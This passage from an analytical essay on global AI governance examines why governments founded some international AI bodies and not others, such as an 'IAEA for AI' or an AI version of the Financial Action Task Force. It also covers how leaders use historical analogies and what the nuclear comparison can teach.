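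Calls in 2023 for a new IAEA also went against a longer trend, because governments had largely stopped creating treaty-based international organisations. In Microsoft's 2024 collection, the political scientist Julia Morse counts 66 such organisations in 1945 and 313 at the end of the Cold War. Since then governments have preferred informal bodies, whose number has more than doubled to nearly 150. *International AI Institutions* likewise warns that proposals for new organisations often underestimate how far states now prefer to adapt existing ones.

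Two cases go against this explanation. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with its own agreement and headquarters, and Bengio's team has produced two full reports without a permanent international home. The laboratory model also had an available host. Sunak wanted an AI research body under CERN's auspices in 2023, but it was never created.

### The sponsor's own interests

Britain wanted a regulator in London, France wanted investors, India wanted customers and China wanted support from developing countries. Each sponsor's interests predict the agenda of what it founded better than any precedent does, and they also explain why the summits' subject changed with the host.

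This explanation is weak because it can fit almost any outcome after the event. If Britain had founded a watchdog, people would have said that it served British interests. Sunak's proposed watchdog does at least show that a sponsor's interest is not enough on its own.

A model that nobody copied helps distinguish between these explanations. Members of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, review one another's laws against money laundering. The task force lists countries that fall short, and banks then cut their business with those countries. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments rather than airlines, and countries with large markets add their own penalties. In May 2021 American regulators found that Mexico's oversight fell below the international standard and barred its airlines from adding routes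 to the United States. They lifted the ban in September 2023, after giving Mexico technical help.

An AI task force of this kind would not send inspectors into laboratories and could start without China. Its reviewers would check laws rather than models and leave company secrets with national regulators. It could be based at the OECD, which already hosts the anti-money-laundering body. Five of the seven explanations therefore predict that governments would have copied that body. Researchers proposed AI versions in 2023, but governments did not adopt them.

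The other two explanations fit better. Governments had not agreed which risks a country's rules ought to control, so reviewers had no standard to apply. And no government with a large market wanted to shut other countries out of it over AI safety. Such penalties get much of their force from the US market, and by 2025 the United States was using its AI centre to resist foreign rules.

The missing laboratory needs an explanation from outside the list. Private investors were already paying for most of what it would have built.

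### The patchwork that Klein and Patrick expected

In March 2024 Klein and Patrick predicted that a "regime complex" would govern AI, rather than a single institution. A regime complex is a set of overlapping bodies with no one in charge, such as governments already have for climate change. They expected this because different bodies can work on different parts of the problem at once, governments can choose different partners for each part, and progress does not have to wait for a treaty. They also expected drawbacks, including gaps, duplication, rival groups, and countries choosing whichever forum suited them.

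They were right about the general shape and the drawbacks. Kazakhstan, for instance, has joined both an American group and a Chinese one. They thought the G7 might set up a body to assess how countries applied the Hiroshima code, but the G7 handed the code to the OECD, which asks companies rather than governments how they apply it. They also thought the summit's scientific report might grow into a permanent institution, but the UN created a separate panel.

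People disagree about whether a patchwork of institutions is a failure. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) concluded from the history of other regimes that much depends on how well a central body is designed. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favours widening the network over consolidating it. By contrast, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose two leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, treats fragmentation as a danger and calls for a system centred on the UN, with lessons from the IAEA, the IPCC, the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization.

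The World Trade Organization is an odd model to choose in 2025. Its appeal judges stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States had blocked new appointments, which weakened the binding dispute settlement that the report praises. A central body can lose its powers when one large member objects, and a patchwork of institutions at least spreads that risk.

Microsoft's collection focuses on the functions AI needs instead of choosing an institution that AI resembles. The four functions are watching for global risks, setting standards, building scientific agreement and widening access. Microsoft sells AI and computing power, so it would probably object less to spreading these functions over many bodies than to one strong regulator. However, the collection proposes that governments license companies that rent out computing power, which would include Microsoft.

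Morse's chapter takes a more precise framework from the political scientist Robert Keohane, in which international institutions help information flow, make cooperation easier and increase the consequences of breaking rules. The AI bodies in the table do a good deal to help information flow and something to make cooperation easier. Once the convention is in force, it will slightly increase the consequences of breaking rules, mainly by giving other states a legal ground for complaint.

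### Whether leaders think with precedents or justify with them

When a politician calls for an "IAEA for AI", the comparison may have shaped the plan or may only help win support for it. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong studied this question in the American decisions on Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified papers. He concluded that leaders do use comparisons to decide what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and which options are likely to work.

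Three comparisons mattered most in 1965: the Korean War, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954. The Korean comparison helps explain why President Johnson intervened and why he raised the pressure gradually. His advisers remembered that China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced north. If officials had used the comparison only in speeches, it would not explain such a specific choice. Khong also found that leaders often use comparisons poorly, and he used psychology to explain why.

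Brands and Suri (2016), in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy*, are less sure whether officials more often use history to learn or to justify what they have already decided. They see both about equally often. In 2009, when the Obama administration was debating whether to send more troops to Afghanistan, sceptics in the White House read a book about how America had drifted into Vietnam, while the Pentagon preferred one arguing that the army had learned how to win there. Critics and supporters of an AI agency have likewise drawn opposite lessons from the IAEA's slow growth.

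Khong's method suggests looking in the AI cases for a precedent that appears in working papers before the decision and accounts for particular choices. The Council of Europe comes closest, because its experts weighed the Council's own earlier treaties in the 2020 study, before anyone drafted the convention. The British rules for the Safety Report, which cite the IPCC, also count. The European Commission fits least well, because it compared both a research council and a fund for data centres to CERN, which can hardly have guided the design of both.

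Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, two Harvard scholars, wanted to make officials better at using historical comparisons. Their *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out short exercises, which *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises. Before anyone proposes a course of action, staff list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers a comparison, they write down the likenesses and the differences. May advised further discussion unless they had found at least three of each.

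Neustadt and May used Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis as their model of good practice. His advisers dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade that were of little use. They kept the comparison between a surprise air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him against the strike.

The similarities and differences are easy to list for an "IAEA for AI". Both technologies have civil and military uses, a few countries lead in both, and both need large plants that are hard to hide. But private companies own the AI, anyone with the file can copy a finished model, and governments have not agreed on what to measure or how much of it is dangerous. Listing these points helps identify the part of the IAEA that might work for AI, its accounting for equipment, without having to settle whether AI is "like" the bomb.

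Neustadt and May also wanted officials to ask what new evidence would change their minds. They named this question after Russell Alexander, a doctor who in 1976 asked it of American officials planning to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu. Belfield is one of the few advocates of an AI agency to have answered it. He concedes that his scheme would lose much of its purpose if progress stopped depending on scale.

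### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Hatz's review covers only the nuclear precedent. She searched two citation databases, a preprint repository and the open web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and checked reference lists for more. She included work that was mainly about AI, drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations. The 43 works she kept fell into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

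She found that scholars put the comparison to three uses that do not require the technologies to be alike:

- Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into a theory of how rivals might deter one another from seizing a lead in AI.
- Some look for warnings. Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and concludes that developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead at the end.
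- Some use the history to widen the range of proposals that people will consider. Zaidi and Dafoe show that between 1944 and 1951 serious politicians discussed giving up national control of the atom.

The critics she cites reply that the two cases differ too much. Besides the objections Belfield tried to answer, they point out that nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon, while AI is a general technology with uses across the economy. Brands and Suri argue more generally that the differences between two periods almost always matter more than the similarities.

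Hatz reasonably answers that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But her selection criteria favour her conclusion. A scholar who thought the comparison worthless would seldom write a paper drawing recommendations from it, so the review is better evidence of how the comparison helps those who use it than of whether it misleads everyone else.

Misuse of nuclear analogies is a greater worry outside universities. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is not a weapon system, but politicians were less careful. The American commission that wanted a new Manhattan Project also drew on nuclear history, and people who had called for an IAEA for AI could not control which part of that history their listeners remembered.

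### What so few cases cannot prove

The table lists eleven institutions that exist and one that does not. Seven explanations, each either present or absent, make 128 possible combinations, so most combinations have no case to test them. The cases are also not independent. The same British officials worked on the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley summit, Bengio chairs two of the scientific bodies, and the change of administration in Washington in January 2025 affected nearly all the cases at once.

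The explanations also overlap. An inspectorate would have required states to give up some sovereignty, needed American and Chinese consent, and depended on untested verification, so its absence supports all three explanations equally. Wasil and colleagues draw lessons about inspection and benefit sharing from five security arrangements, but governments agreed to all five. Without failed negotiations for comparison, the cases cannot show what brings governments to agree.

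Change within a single case is better evidence. The United States joined the Global Partnership only after negotiators had narrowed it. France and Canada sponsored it throughout, so the new terms are a likely cause of the US decision.

Three years is also a short time to judge that a model has been rejected, because the IAEA opened more than a decade after the Baruch Plan.

Khong could test his argument because officials talked to him and the government had released the papers. British departments normally send their files to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until about 2044 to read what Sunak's advisers wrote about the IAEA and the IPCC.
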